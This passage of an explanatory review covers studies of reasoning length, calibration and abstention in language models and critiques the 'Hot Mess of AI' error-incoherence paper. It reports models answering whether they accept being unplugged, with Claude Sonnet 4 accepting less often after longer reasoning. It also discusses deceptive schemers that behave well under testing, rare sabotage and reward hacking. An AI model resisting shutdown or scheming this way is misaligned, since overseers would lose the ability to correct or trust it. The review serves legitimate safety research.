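| Predict a student's grade from lifestyle data | Claude Opus 4 and some others made larger errors | Their predictions relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress |
| Solve a logic puzzle with many linked clues | Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1 became less accurate | They tested too many arrangements and doubted sound deductions |

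In the third task, for example, the model reads the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then has to say how many rooms there are. The answer is one. With requested budgets, o3 did better when irrelevant puzzles surrounded the question, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognize. On the grades task, showing the model 8 or 16 students with their real grades largely corrected its reliance on the wrong features.

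Gema and colleagues also asked models how they felt about being unplugged. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the answer that accepted this 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% of the time with a lot. For o3, acceptance rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Trends on most of the other safety questions were weak or noisy, so the drop in acceptance is a result for one model on one type of question.

When R1 chose how long to reason about the counting question with five pieces of irrelevant mathematics, its accuracy fell from 70% in the shortest of its five samples to 30% in the longest. Requesting longer reasoning caused no such drop. Gema and colleagues conclude from a similar difference on the logic puzzles that models overthink more when they choose the length themselves. Another explanation is that attempts become long because they go wrong, so length is mainly a sign of failure. The requested budgets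 may also have changed R1's length too little to cause the same drop.

In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) assigned reasoning length at random, which makes it easier to tell whether length caused a change in accuracy. Seven models answered 45 questions under five length conditions, from no reasoning to unlimited reasoning, with five repetitions each. Before collecting the data, Bogdan predicted that longer reasoning would hurt on deeply uncertain questions, such as one-off forecasts and open-ended dilemmas. Accuracy on these questions fell by 17.3 points, with a 95% credible interval of 7.7 to 25.5. Control questions with definite answers showed no such loss.

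The effect was clear in the medium-sized open models but uncertain in the two frontier systems, and the two weakest models showed no effect or the opposite one. Accuracy on an open-ended dilemma also depends on the scoring rules. If they reward commitment to one position, a long answer that weighs several may lose marks without being worse. The study is a single-author preprint, and there is still little evidence that longer reasoning makes the strongest models of 2026 less accurate.

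### Missing facts and missing information

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact or choose between candidate answers, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. In Podolak and Verma's test, accuracy on 126 factual questions was 51% with no reasoning and 53% with about 200 tokens, a difference of two or three questions. Larger budgets didn't improve accuracy further. Mei and colleagues also found only a small gain from higher reasoning effort on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions.

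A model that lacks a fact should decline to answer, but accuracy doesn't show whether it does. If a model is right half the time, the other half could be all false answers or all refusals, which have different consequences for the user. Podolak and Verma, and Mei and colleagues, asked models for an answer and a confidence level every time, so their experiments can't show how effort affects the rate of refusals.

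*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) measured abstention separately, using questions that should not get a direct answer, such as a school mathematics problem with one necessary number removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to abstain if so. Seven reasoning models correctly abstained on unanswerable questions less often than they correctly answered answerable ones. Versions of the models without reasoning training showed the opposite pattern.

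The reasoning models' traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Yet the models needed no more than about a quarter of the trace to identify what was missing. The researchers cut generation at 10,000 tokens, so some models may have failed to abstain only because they never reached a final response.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four smaller models by rewarding correct responses and penalizing reasoning that continued after it was clear from the trace whether information was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, traces became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer ordinary questions. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so some of the improvement may come from practice at abstaining. The result supports training a model to stop reasoning at the right point, but it doesn't show that a lower effort setting would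 have the same effect on an existing model.

### Confidence after reasoning

Longer reasoning may also make a model's stated confidence more informative, even when accuracy doesn't change. Podolak and Verma compared the confidence their model stated with the semantic entropy of ten short answers. Over all 270 questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88, while stated confidence with no reasoning had 0.56. With 100 to 500 reasoning tokens, its AUROC rose to as much as 0.80. Stated confidence nearly matched semantic entropy at 200 tokens on factual questions and at 3,500 on mathematics.

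The ten short answers together used about 220 tokens per question. At this token budget, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 on factual questions and 0.73 on mathematics, while semantic entropy had 0.89 and 0.86. The two signals predict errors in different answers. Stated confidence applies to the answer given after reasoning, which was right 56% of the time on mathematics, while semantic entropy applies to the most common short answer, which was right 25% of the time.

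Podolak and Verma interpret the trace as a kind of internal resampling. On this view, the model can't gauge its own uncertainty without first writing down alternative answers, which its stated confidence then summarizes. To test this, they gave only the trace to another model, GPT-4o mini, which listed the candidate answers and estimated how likely the first model was to choose each one. At about 3,400 tokens, the entropy of these estimates had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the first model's stated confidence (0.851).

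The test shows that the trace contains useful information about uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the model lacked such information before it started writing. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.57, so they often ranked answers differently. Even without reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions. Kossen and colleagues' probes also predicted semantic entropy from other models' hidden states before those models had written anything. A model may have information about its uncertainty that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

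Candidates within one trace also differ from independent samples, because each one depends on the text before it. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that if a model commits to its first hypothesis, later text will tend to support it, so confidence rises while the chance of being right stays the same. In a small experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a model that interprets images reasoned and answered repeatedly with all its earlier answers in its context. After one round, the probability it assigned to its answer was already close to 1, but its accuracy did not improve.

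Mei and colleagues found that with more reasoning, models become more confident even on questions they still get wrong. They selected the questions that a model got wrong at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. From low to high effort, this error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On GPQA as a whole, where higher effort improved accuracy, the average calibration error fell by 5.5 points.

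*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's confidence as the probability it gives to the option letter it chooses. Seven models without reasoning training answered MMLU questions directly and then after reasoning step by step. Reasoning raised this probability for both right and wrong answers, but more for wrong ones. This may be partly because right answers already had higher probabilities, which left less room to rise.

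Reasoning before answering raised calibration error for five of the seven models but lowered it for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which became more accurate. On questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, calibration error rose for all seven, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Since the answers were the same, reasoning had raised the models' confidence without making them right more often. The probability a model gives to an option's letter partly measures how well the letter fits the text the model has just written.

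These findings are compatible with Podolak and Verma's because the AUROC of stated confidence can improve even if confidence is too high everywhere. Podolak and Verma also prompted the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence and consider what it might be missing, and each inserted "Wait" encouraged more doubt. In their test, average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%, while confidence in right answers stayed near 95%. Fu and colleagues only asked for step-by-step reasoning, in which a model can argue for one answer without considering others.

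A model that expresses more doubt in its reasoning trace doesn't necessarily give better answers or better confidence estimates. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analyzed 15,282 traces from 15 models and found that training models to reason made them acknowledge uncertainty more often. Acknowledging uncertainty was often unrelated or negatively related to correctness, while well-calibrated confidence was among the strongest positive signs of it.

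Mei and colleagues gave each reasoning trace to a fresh copy of the same model and told it to look for flaws. This improved calibration for R1 and o3-mini but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Weak judges can be especially easy to persuade. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of the answers to a set of factual questions when only 23.2% were right, and accepted even more after seeing the reasoning. Podolak and Verma's reader, by contrast, predicted which answer the first model would give and did not have to judge whether the argument was sound.

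## Incoherence measured as variation between samples

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., ICLR 2026) splits a model's error into a part that stays the same between samples and a part that varies. The paper uses the result to predict how more capable systems will fail.

### Bias and variance

A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high has a bias. One that reads two degrees too high or too low at random is right on average but has variance. Both have an average squared error of 4, and in general

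error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance between single predictions and their average.

Statisticians usually use this formula to study how a training method's predictions change when they retrain a model on other data or with another random seed. Hägele and colleagues instead kept one trained model fixed and repeated the question. On GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different sets of example questions before each test question and drew three samples with each set, or 30 samples per question. If a model switches answers when the examples change, this counts as variance, even if resampling a single prompt would show none.

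Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error,

with both sums taken over all the questions. Questions with more error therefore have more influence on the result. A value of 0 means that the model repeats its mistakes exactly, and higher values mean that more of the error varies between samples.

The main results use a version based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The frontier models stated a probability for every option, and a sample's error is −ln of the probability it gave to the right one. If a model gives the right answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.9 in one sample and 0.1 in another, the average error is 1.20. The average prediction, a normalized geometric mean, is 0.5 for each option, so the bias term is −ln 0.5 = 0.69.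 The other 0.51 is variance, and the error-incoherence is 0.51 / 1.20 = 0.42.

The Brier version uses squared distances between probabilities and gives 0.39 for the same example. A third version, for 0/1 error, uses only the option a model chooses. Its bias is 1 if the most common answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and its variance is the chance that a sample differs from the most common answer. Bias and variance don't simply add up over a set of questions, because variation helps when the most common answer is wrong. Hägele and colleagues therefore plot them separately without calculating a ratio. All three versions showed the same general pattern.

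### A worked case with definite answers

If every sample gives one definite answer, the Brier version for a single question depends only on p and the collision index C, the chance that two wrong answers match:

error-incoherence = [1 + p − (1 − p)C] / 2.

This formula isn't in the paper, but it follows from the Brier definition in four steps:

1. Write each answer as a list of zeros with a single 1 for the chosen option. A right sample has a squared distance of 0 from the right answer and a wrong one has 1² + 1² = 2, so the average error is 2(1 − p).
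2. The variance is the average squared length of the samples, which is 1, minus the squared length of their average, which is Σ q(a)², where q(a) is the probability of answer a.
3. Σ q(a)² is also the chance that two samples match. They are both right with probability p² and match on a wrong answer with probability (1 − p)²C. The variance is therefore 1 − p² − (1 − p)²C, which equals (1 − p)[1 + p − (1 − p)C].
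4. Dividing this by 2(1 − p) gives the formula.

After a wrong answer, a new sample is right with probability p and repeats the mistake with probability (1 − p)C on average. Error-incoherence is above 0.5 if a new sample is more likely to correct the mistake than to repeat it, and below 0.5 if repeating it is more likely. Questions A and B from the discussion of voting fall on opposite sides of this line, although p is 0.4 on both:

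| Answers to one question | p | C | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Question B: all errors coincide | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Random guesses among four options | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Never right, and never the same answer twice | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Question A: errors split evenly over two answers | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Right 99% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |

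At a fixed C, the ratio rises with accuracy. The highest value in the table belongs to a model that rarely errs and always gives the same wrong answer when it does. A model that confabulates a new wrong answer in every sample gets only 0.50, because the average of its answers gives the right one no probability, which counts as bias. A high error-incoherence therefore does not necessarily mean a high rate of confabulation.

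The value also depends heavily on the version. When answers are definite, the KL version requires the logarithm of zero, so Hägele and colleagues replace zeros with a probability of about 10⁻¹². Questions A and B then score about 0.99 and 0.67, instead of 0.55 and 0.40. The order is the same, but a statement like "most of the error is variance" can be true in one version and false in another.

### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

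Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They did the work in summer 2025, so the paper's "frontier models" are from that time. The tasks were GPQA, MMLU, the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, and safety questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected.

They sorted the questions by average reasoning length, divided them into equal groups and calculated each group's error-incoherence. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length across the models and tasks, though at different rates. On GPQA, the slopes differed between model families, but the Qwen3 models had nearly identical values and slopes at every size, even though the larger ones were more accurate. In a regression on the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

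The questions with longer traces were also harder for the models. When Hägele and colleagues split each question's samples at the median length, incoherence was still higher in the longer half. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* considers this comparison inconclusive.

On SWE-bench, length is the number of actions, and error is the share of unit tests that a repair fails. A unit test has only two outcomes, so all its failures are the same, C is 1, and the formula for error-incoherence reduces to p, the share of runs that pass the test. A test that passes in 27 of 30 runs has a value of 0.9, and one that passes in 3 of 30 has a value of 0.1. Together they have a value of 0.18, because the second test accounts for nine-tenths of the failures.

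Apart from how the tasks are weighted, error-incoherence on SWE-bench is the chance that a new run would pass a test that the last run failed. This chance was higher on tasks where the models took more actions. OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest starting value and the steepest rise of all the models, while OpenAI's other model, o4-mini, started higher. The practical meaning of the result is clearest on SWE-bench, where failures in long repairs are more often ones that another attempt might avoid.

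Some of the safety questions were multiple-choice, so responses could be compared with the answer that the test's makers labelled as safe. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between options A and B in almost every sample, but Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest. The other questions were open-ended and had no single right answer from which to calculate bias, so the researchers converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured only the variance. With few exceptions, variance rose with reasoning length. But more varied answers to an open question needn't contain more errors. If asked to name a moon of Jupiter, for example, a model can give several different answers that are all right.

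They also looked for signs of self-correction by dividing the number of times "Wait" occurs in a Qwen3 trace by the trace's length. On GPQA, this rate had no clear relation to error-incoherence. On MMLU, questions with a higher rate had higher error-incoherence at every model size. Needless self-correction may make the answers vary, or the models may write "Wait" more often on questions where their answers already vary.

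### Larger models

Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them and compared Qwen3 models of different sizes within each group. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easy questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Accuracy improved with size in every group. Bias also fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions, so its share of the remaining error grew. Gemma 3 showed the same tendency on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not.

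Some of the decline on easy questions may come from wrong answer keys, since Hägele and colleagues assume that every key is right. As a model improves, it makes fewer real mistakes on easy questions, but where the key is wrong, its correct answers are consistently marked as errors. Tan and colleagues found that larger models make fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, which also fits the easy questions better than the hard ones.

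Incoherence rose more clearly with capability in two other tests. One is a small survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, first published in 2023. Four people listed 60 AI models, living things, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six more ranked it by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

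The other is an experiment in which very small language models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, learned to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables by taking small steps downhill. The bowl curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, which makes it harder to descend. Hägele and colleagues generated 20,000 of these descents and trained the models to predict each next step, written as digits. Each trained model then generated its own descents from 4,096 starting points, taking 2,048 steps from each.

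Larger models ended closer to the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so error-incoherence rose with size. The researchers conclude that the models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The variance in this experiment can't fully support that conclusion. The models ran at temperature zero, so the same starting point always led to the same path, and all the variation came from the different starting points. Suppose a model starts equally often 10 units to the left and 10 units to the right of the bottom, and always stops 1 unit short. Its average end point is exactly at the bottom, so it has no bias and its entire error counts as variance, even though it makes the same predictable mistake every time. The experiment may still reveal something about how small models learn to optimize, but it doesn't measure how much a model's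 answers vary when the same question is resampled.

### Reasoning budgets and ensembles

With larger reasoning budgets, the models became more accurate on GPQA, and error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. In contrast, error-incoherence was higher in naturally long traces than in short ones for the same question, and this difference was much larger than the effect of the budget. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget gives a model more room to backtrack and correct itself, but they did not test this explanation, and the providers don't publish how their budget settings work.

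The worked case suggests that error-incoherence should rise if p rises and C stays the same. For it to fall even slightly, the remaining errors must have become more alike, or become concentrated on questions that the model nearly always gets wrong. Either would fit Althoubi's finding that turning reasoning on makes wrong answers coincide more often. The comparison is loose, because the budget results come from models that stated probabilities.

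Ensembling, which here means averaging the probabilities from several samples, reduces error-incoherence much more reliably. If a model's single samples have variance V, the average of E independent samples has variance V/E, while the bias stays the same. Error-incoherence is then

(V/E) / (bias² + V/E).

If a model has equal squared bias and variance, its incoherence is 0.50 with one sample, 0.20 with four combined, and 0.03 with 32. These figures assume that variance falls as 1/E, where E is the number of samples combined. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern in o4-mini when they drew 320 samples per GPQA question and formed ten separate groups of up to 32.

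Unlike voting, averaging can't change the bias. Averaging a very large number of definite answers would reduce the Brier error from 1.2 to 0.54 on Question A and to 0.72 on Question B. A large vote would reduce it to 0 on Question A, where the right answer is the most common, but raise it to 2 on Question B. Error-incoherence disappears with both methods.

Neither method is much use to a system that acts in the world. Such a system usually can't carry out a task 32 times and average the results, because many actions can't be undone.

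### From varied errors to industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues draw a conclusion about advanced AI that rests on four premises:

1. A system that pursues the wrong goal fails in a consistent way, so its errors are mostly bias. A system that pursues no stable goal fails in varied ways, so its errors are mostly variance.
2. The share of variance rises as models reason and act for longer.
3. Larger models don't reliably have a smaller share.
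4. More capable systems will take on longer and harder tasks.

They conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They don't say that such a system would be safe, and they make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake, since a model that learns a badly chosen objective well will pursue it consistently. They therefore want relatively more research on misspecified goals and on reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in a way the developers didn't intend.

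Most of the criticism concerns the first premise. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM objects that the ratio can be close to 1 even when the errors are tiny. His example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, but he sees no reason to conclude that it could not pursue a harmful goal coherently.

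Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position, because any goal the model pursued against its training would vary between runs and over time. But the ratio doesn't guarantee that. In the last row of the table, all the errors are identical, yet the ratio is 0.99. A model that did as it was told in 999 runs out of 1,000 and carried out one particular act of sabotage in the other would have an error-incoherence of 0.999. The small total error is reassuring in both examples, but the high ratio adds no further reassurance. The collision index would distinguish rare sabotage from rare confusion, because it compares the errors only with one another.

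RobertM also points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, and Sohl-Dickstein accepts this. One commenter defended the measure by saying that it's meant for highly capable systems, so odd results for very simple ones matter little. That is a fair defence of how Hägele and colleagues use the measure, but it means low incoherence alone can't show that a model is pursuing anything.

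RobertM's objection about ability is more damaging. A model can be consistently wrong because it can't do better, rather than because it is inclined towards another outcome. He argued that the small models in the optimizer experiment were biased because they failed to follow the path. Sohl-Dickstein answered that he didn't understand the distinction and asked whether RobertM meant intention. The distinction matters for the benchmarks too. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question in all 30 samples has bias, but this probably reflects a misconception. GPQA can therefore show how the balance of bias and variance changes, but not whether a model has a goal of its own.

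RobertM's last objection to this premise is that it ignores deceptive schemers, models that behave well during testing to pursue another goal later. Sohl-Dickstein considers scheming a clear case of bias, since a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true if the schemer acts while researchers are measuring it, but one that waits would show only its ordinary mistakes, which could vary as much as any other model's.

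The same commenter gave a better argument for the first premise than the paper does. A very capable system with the wrong objective should usually know the best way to achieve it and take that way every time, so errors that vary a lot are some evidence that a system isn't like this. Another commenter replied that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors chooses each move a third of the time, and would count as incoherent under a measure that compared those moves with one target. Even the defender described the results as "extremely weak evidence" about whether advanced AI will be more prone to confusion than scheming.

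RobertM largely accepts the second premise and says the paper could honestly have reported that incoherence increases with task length. He disputes how the paper presents the third premise, arguing that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3 on MMLU, error-incoherence fell as model size increased in four of five question groups and rose only slightly in the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, since incoherence clearly rises with model size in two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison.

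The survey records people's opinions about a different kind of coherence, and the optimizer experiment measures variation between starting points. The results for language models answering the same questions repeatedly are mixed. They support the cautious form of the third premise, that size doesn't reliably reduce error-incoherence, but not the suggestion that size generally increases it.

### Why capable systems might be incoherent

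Hägele and colleagues also give two general reasons to expect the trends to extend to future systems, but test neither. They describe a language model as a dynamical system, in which a fixed rule, possibly involving chance, takes each state of the text to the next. They argue that systems that optimize a fixed goal make up a zero fraction of all possible dynamical systems, so a model will not become one without considerable effort.

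RobertM answers, with an argument he got from Claude, that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic. Models do both, because training doesn't choose systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein agrees and says this is his point, since every useful property takes work. But then his argument doesn't show that reliable optimization will be harder to train than the right goal. RobertM adds that AI companies are already working hard to build systems that solve difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this work reduces the total error but puts no meaningful pressure on how the error divides into bias and variance.

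The second reason is that variance builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. This alone doesn't explain why variance's share of the error should rise, because bias can also build up, and faster. If each of n steps adds an independent random error with variance v, the total variance is nv. If each step also adds the same small error d in the same direction, the total bias is nd, and its square, n²d², exceeds nv after enough steps. Real tasks are more complicated than a sum of errors.

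Sohl-Dickstein argues more broadly that measured trends have a better record than thought experiments. Scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, have often held from toy systems up to large models, and he expects trends in the two parts of the error to be similarly useful. This is a reason to measure them, but the trends with model size here are noisy and change direction with question difficulty, so it's unclear which trend to extend.

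### A narrower name

One of the paper's authors commented on RobertM's post that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. High error-incoherence means that errors have low consistency across samples. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the blog post, which he said the team had written much more hastily than the paper.

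The paper and the blog post have both changed since. The conference abstract said that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act, whereas the revised paper says that their failures do. The revised paper also uses "error-incoherence" in its appendices, though much of the main text still uses "incoherence". The blog post now calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence", and it has a new paragraph on the limits of the method. Researchers need a well-defined target, such as a right answer or a unit test, to measure bias, so they can't learn much from the method about open-ended or hidden goals.

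The revised abstract still suggests a future in which AI systems sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The new wording describes more clearly what Hägele and colleagues measured, but it doesn't fix the first premise of this inference, which connects that measurement to goals.

### Other kinds of coherence

Error-incoherence compares separate samples, so it doesn't measure whether a model is consistent within one transcript. The author who proposed the narrower name listed such consistency as a separate property that the paper did not study. Chakrabarti's follow-on errors, for example, can be consistent within each response but change from one response to the next.

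A model can also lose track of its task halfway through. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* predicts that this is the main source of the measured incoherence, because information from early in a long text loses influence. The post proposes testing this by repeating the relevant information just before the model makes its decision and seeing whether the failure disappears. Nobody seems to have run this test on these data.

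Consistency of goals is a separate property. In Sohl-Dickstein's survey, the people who ranked coherence had to judge how well an entity's behavior fits a single fixed goal and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on RobertM's post noted that an entity can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other. A person with many unrelated interests doesn't fit a single goal but may pursue each interest well, while someone who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment is undermining themselves. Another commenter judged Google less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it's far more capable. A system can be incoherent in this sense and still be capable enough to do great harm.

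An agent with one steady goal can also vary its actions. A chess program that always tries to win may open with a different move in every game. It would have high error-incoherence on a test that counted one opening as the right answer, but the variation would disappear if the test scored only who won. Whether error-incoherence has any bearing on goals therefore depends on which outcome the test measures.

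A set of beliefs is logically consistent if all of them could be true together. Resampling one question can't test this, because the contradiction may be between answers to different questions. Suppose a model answers in every sample that Anna is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl, and Carl is older than Anna. At least one of these answers must be false, but none of them varies between samples, so the model's error-incoherence on the three questions is zero.

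## Separating incoherence from difficulty

Long traces, scattered answers and errors tend to occur together, and there are two competing explanations. The incoherence explanation is that a model's reasoning is unstable, and its final answer depends more on chance the longer it reasons. The difficulty explanation is that hard questions cause all three, so a long trace identifies a hard question but gives no further information about its answer. The two explanations predict different results when a model answers the same question repeatedly. If difficulty is the whole explanation, the model's long attempts at a question should be as accurate and consistent as its short ones.

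### What difficulty alone can produce

In the earlier example of an easy question with short traces and a hard one with long traces, length had an AUROC of 0.81 although it had no relation to success within either question. The model was right 90% of the time on the easy question and 30% of the time on the hard one, so a hundred samples of each give:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, short traces | 90 | 10 |
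| Hard question, long traces | 30 | 70 |

If we pick one right sample and one wrong sample at random, the right one comes from the easy question with probability 90/120 = 0.75, and the wrong one comes from the hard question with probability 70/80 = 0.875. The right sample is therefore shorter because it comes from the easier question with probability 0.75 × 0.875 = 0.656. With probability 0.313, both samples come from the same question, where length predicts correctness no better than chance. The AUROC of length is 0.656 + 0.313/2 = 0.81. OpenThinker2's average over ten real datasets was only 0.728, so an AUROC of that size doesn't show that length helps distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

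Many published comparisons pool questions in this way. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's wrong answers tended to have longer traces than its right ones on three benchmarks. The researchers had at least ten samples per question but compared all the right answers with all the wrong ones, so the result fits either reading. They also trained the model to stop soon after it first reached a right answer. This shortened traces by 28%, and average accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.7%. If the extra text had been causing many of the errors, accuracy should have risen.

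Difficulty can also produce the trend in error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between samples, but less directly. If two wrong answers match half of the time on both questions in the example, the formula for definite answers gives an error-incoherence of 0.93 on the easy question and 0.48 on the hard one. A lower success rate by itself therefore reduces error-incoherence, yet Hägele and colleagues found higher error-incoherence on questions with longer traces, where accuracy was lower.

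The trend can still come from difficulty, because average accuracy doesn't show how errors are distributed over questions. If a model always gets nine of ten easy questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth, its accuracy is 90% and its error-incoherence is 0. If, on each of ten harder questions, it is right half of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, its accuracy is 50% and its error-incoherence is 0.5. Questions with long traces may include more that the model gets right only some of the time.

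### Long and short attempts at the same question

Hägele and colleagues split each GPQA question's samples into two groups at the median length, keeping the reasoning budget fixed. On SWE-bench, they split each task's runs at the median number of actions. Every question contributes to both groups, so neither group has harder questions than the other.

Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half on both benchmarks, while accuracy was about the same. The simple difficulty explanation doesn't predict this. Since accuracy was similar, outcomes on a given question must have been less repeatable in the longer half. Either wrong answers matched less often, or right answers were spread more evenly over the questions. For example, short attempts might always succeed on one question and always fail in the same way on another, while long attempts succeed 80% of the time on the first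 and 20% on the second. Accuracy averages 50% in both cases, but error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.32.

The equal accuracy also limits what we can infer about confidence from this result. On GPQA, these models' longer attempts were hardly more likely to be wrong than their shorter ones, so length would be little help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

Each half has only about 15 samples per question, whereas estimates in a check on o3-mini took around 30 samples to stabilize. This adds noise, but it should affect both halves equally. A bigger concern is that the GPQA samples for each question used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt. If some sets led to longer reasoning, the split partly sorts samples by prompt. The SWE-bench runs showed the same pattern without this variation, so prompt differences are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

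A critic on LessWrong accepted the correlation but attributed it to the questions rather than the model. On many questions, more of the answer options might have a plausible long argument than a plausible short one. Suppose a physics question has a shortcut that leads to option B, and any argument for A, C or D takes at least a page. Short attempts will then all end at B and long ones will reach different answers, whichever model writes them.

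This objection weakens the claim that long reasoning makes a model erratic, but the model still reached different answers to the same question. That variation is at least partly due to the model, because a model that could tell good long arguments from bad ones would settle on one option even in this case.

The existing evidence on the objection is indirect. The trend across questions was nearly identical in Qwen3 models of every size, as one would expect if the questions caused it, but it differed between model families. In the budget experiment, error-incoherence fell slightly with a larger reasoning budget for every model except Sonnet 4. This counts against the objection, because if longer arguments support more options, a larger budget should make answers vary more. It also counts against the idea that extra length itself makes a model erratic. The result fits better with a third possibility,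 that some attempts go wrong early and then become both long and unpredictable.

One could test the objection directly by having a strong model argue for each option in 500 tokens and again in 5,000, then having people who know the subject count the options with a plausible case at each length. If the count is the same, the objection fails. Another test would be to cut the attempts at the same early point, before they differ in length, and resample the rest of each one many times. If the beginnings of attempts that became long already lead to more scattered answers, the cause is something that happened early in those attempts.

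### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

When small models work on mathematics, their long attempts at a problem are much more likely to be wrong than their short ones. Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, drew ten responses to each of 150 competition and textbook problems from two models trained on R1's output. For each problem with both right and wrong responses, they compared the average lengths of the two groups. The wrong responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

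Problem difficulty can't explain why wrong responses are longer than right responses to the same problem, but a token limit might. The paper's evaluations stopped responses at 16,000 tokens, and a response that reaches the limit usually has no final answer. Suppose finished responses average 5,000 tokens, whether right or wrong, but half of the wrong responses hit the limit. The wrong ones then average 10,500 tokens, 5,500 more than the right ones, even though length doesn't predict correctness among the finished responses. The 7B model's responses to AIME problems averaged 11,382 tokens, so a good share of them probably hit the limit. Yi and colleagues don't report the difference in length for finished responses alone.

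Some of the gap is probably real, and one of their transcripts shows how it can arise. The problem asks for a nonzero number of dogs, x, that makes two pay ratios equal, and the answer is 5. The smaller model kept getting x = 0, which the problem rules out, so it repeatedly reread the question and started over. An attempt with the right equation would probably have ended much sooner. The trace became long because the model's result contradicted the question, and this contradiction could be detected without the correct answer. In another transcript, a very long response broke down into stray words and strings of "Wait".

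*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found the same pattern on GPQA Diamond and HARP, a set of mathematics problems. Shorter traces for the same question were generally right more often, especially on the harder mathematics problems. The share of steps in failed branches of reasoning correlated with accuracy in every model and was a more consistent predictor than length. According to Hägele and colleagues, the study also found that removing failed branches improved accuracy. If so, failed branches cause some errors themselves and don't only reflect the difficulty of the question.

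These results show that length can carry information about a particular attempt. They support only part of the incoherence reading, because they don't show whether the wrong answers differed from one another. A model that made the same mistake in every failed attempt, and always wrote more after making it, would show the same gap.

### Questions that the model sometimes solves

The relation between length and accuracy also depends on how often the model solves the question. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, drew 64 samples per question on GSM8K and MATH-500 from three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They called a question hard if the model's success rate was at most 25%, easy if it was above 75%, and partially solvable in between. They then measured each sample's length relative to the right answers to the same question,

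z = (length − mean length of the right answers) / standard deviation of those lengths,

and calculated accuracy at each value of z.

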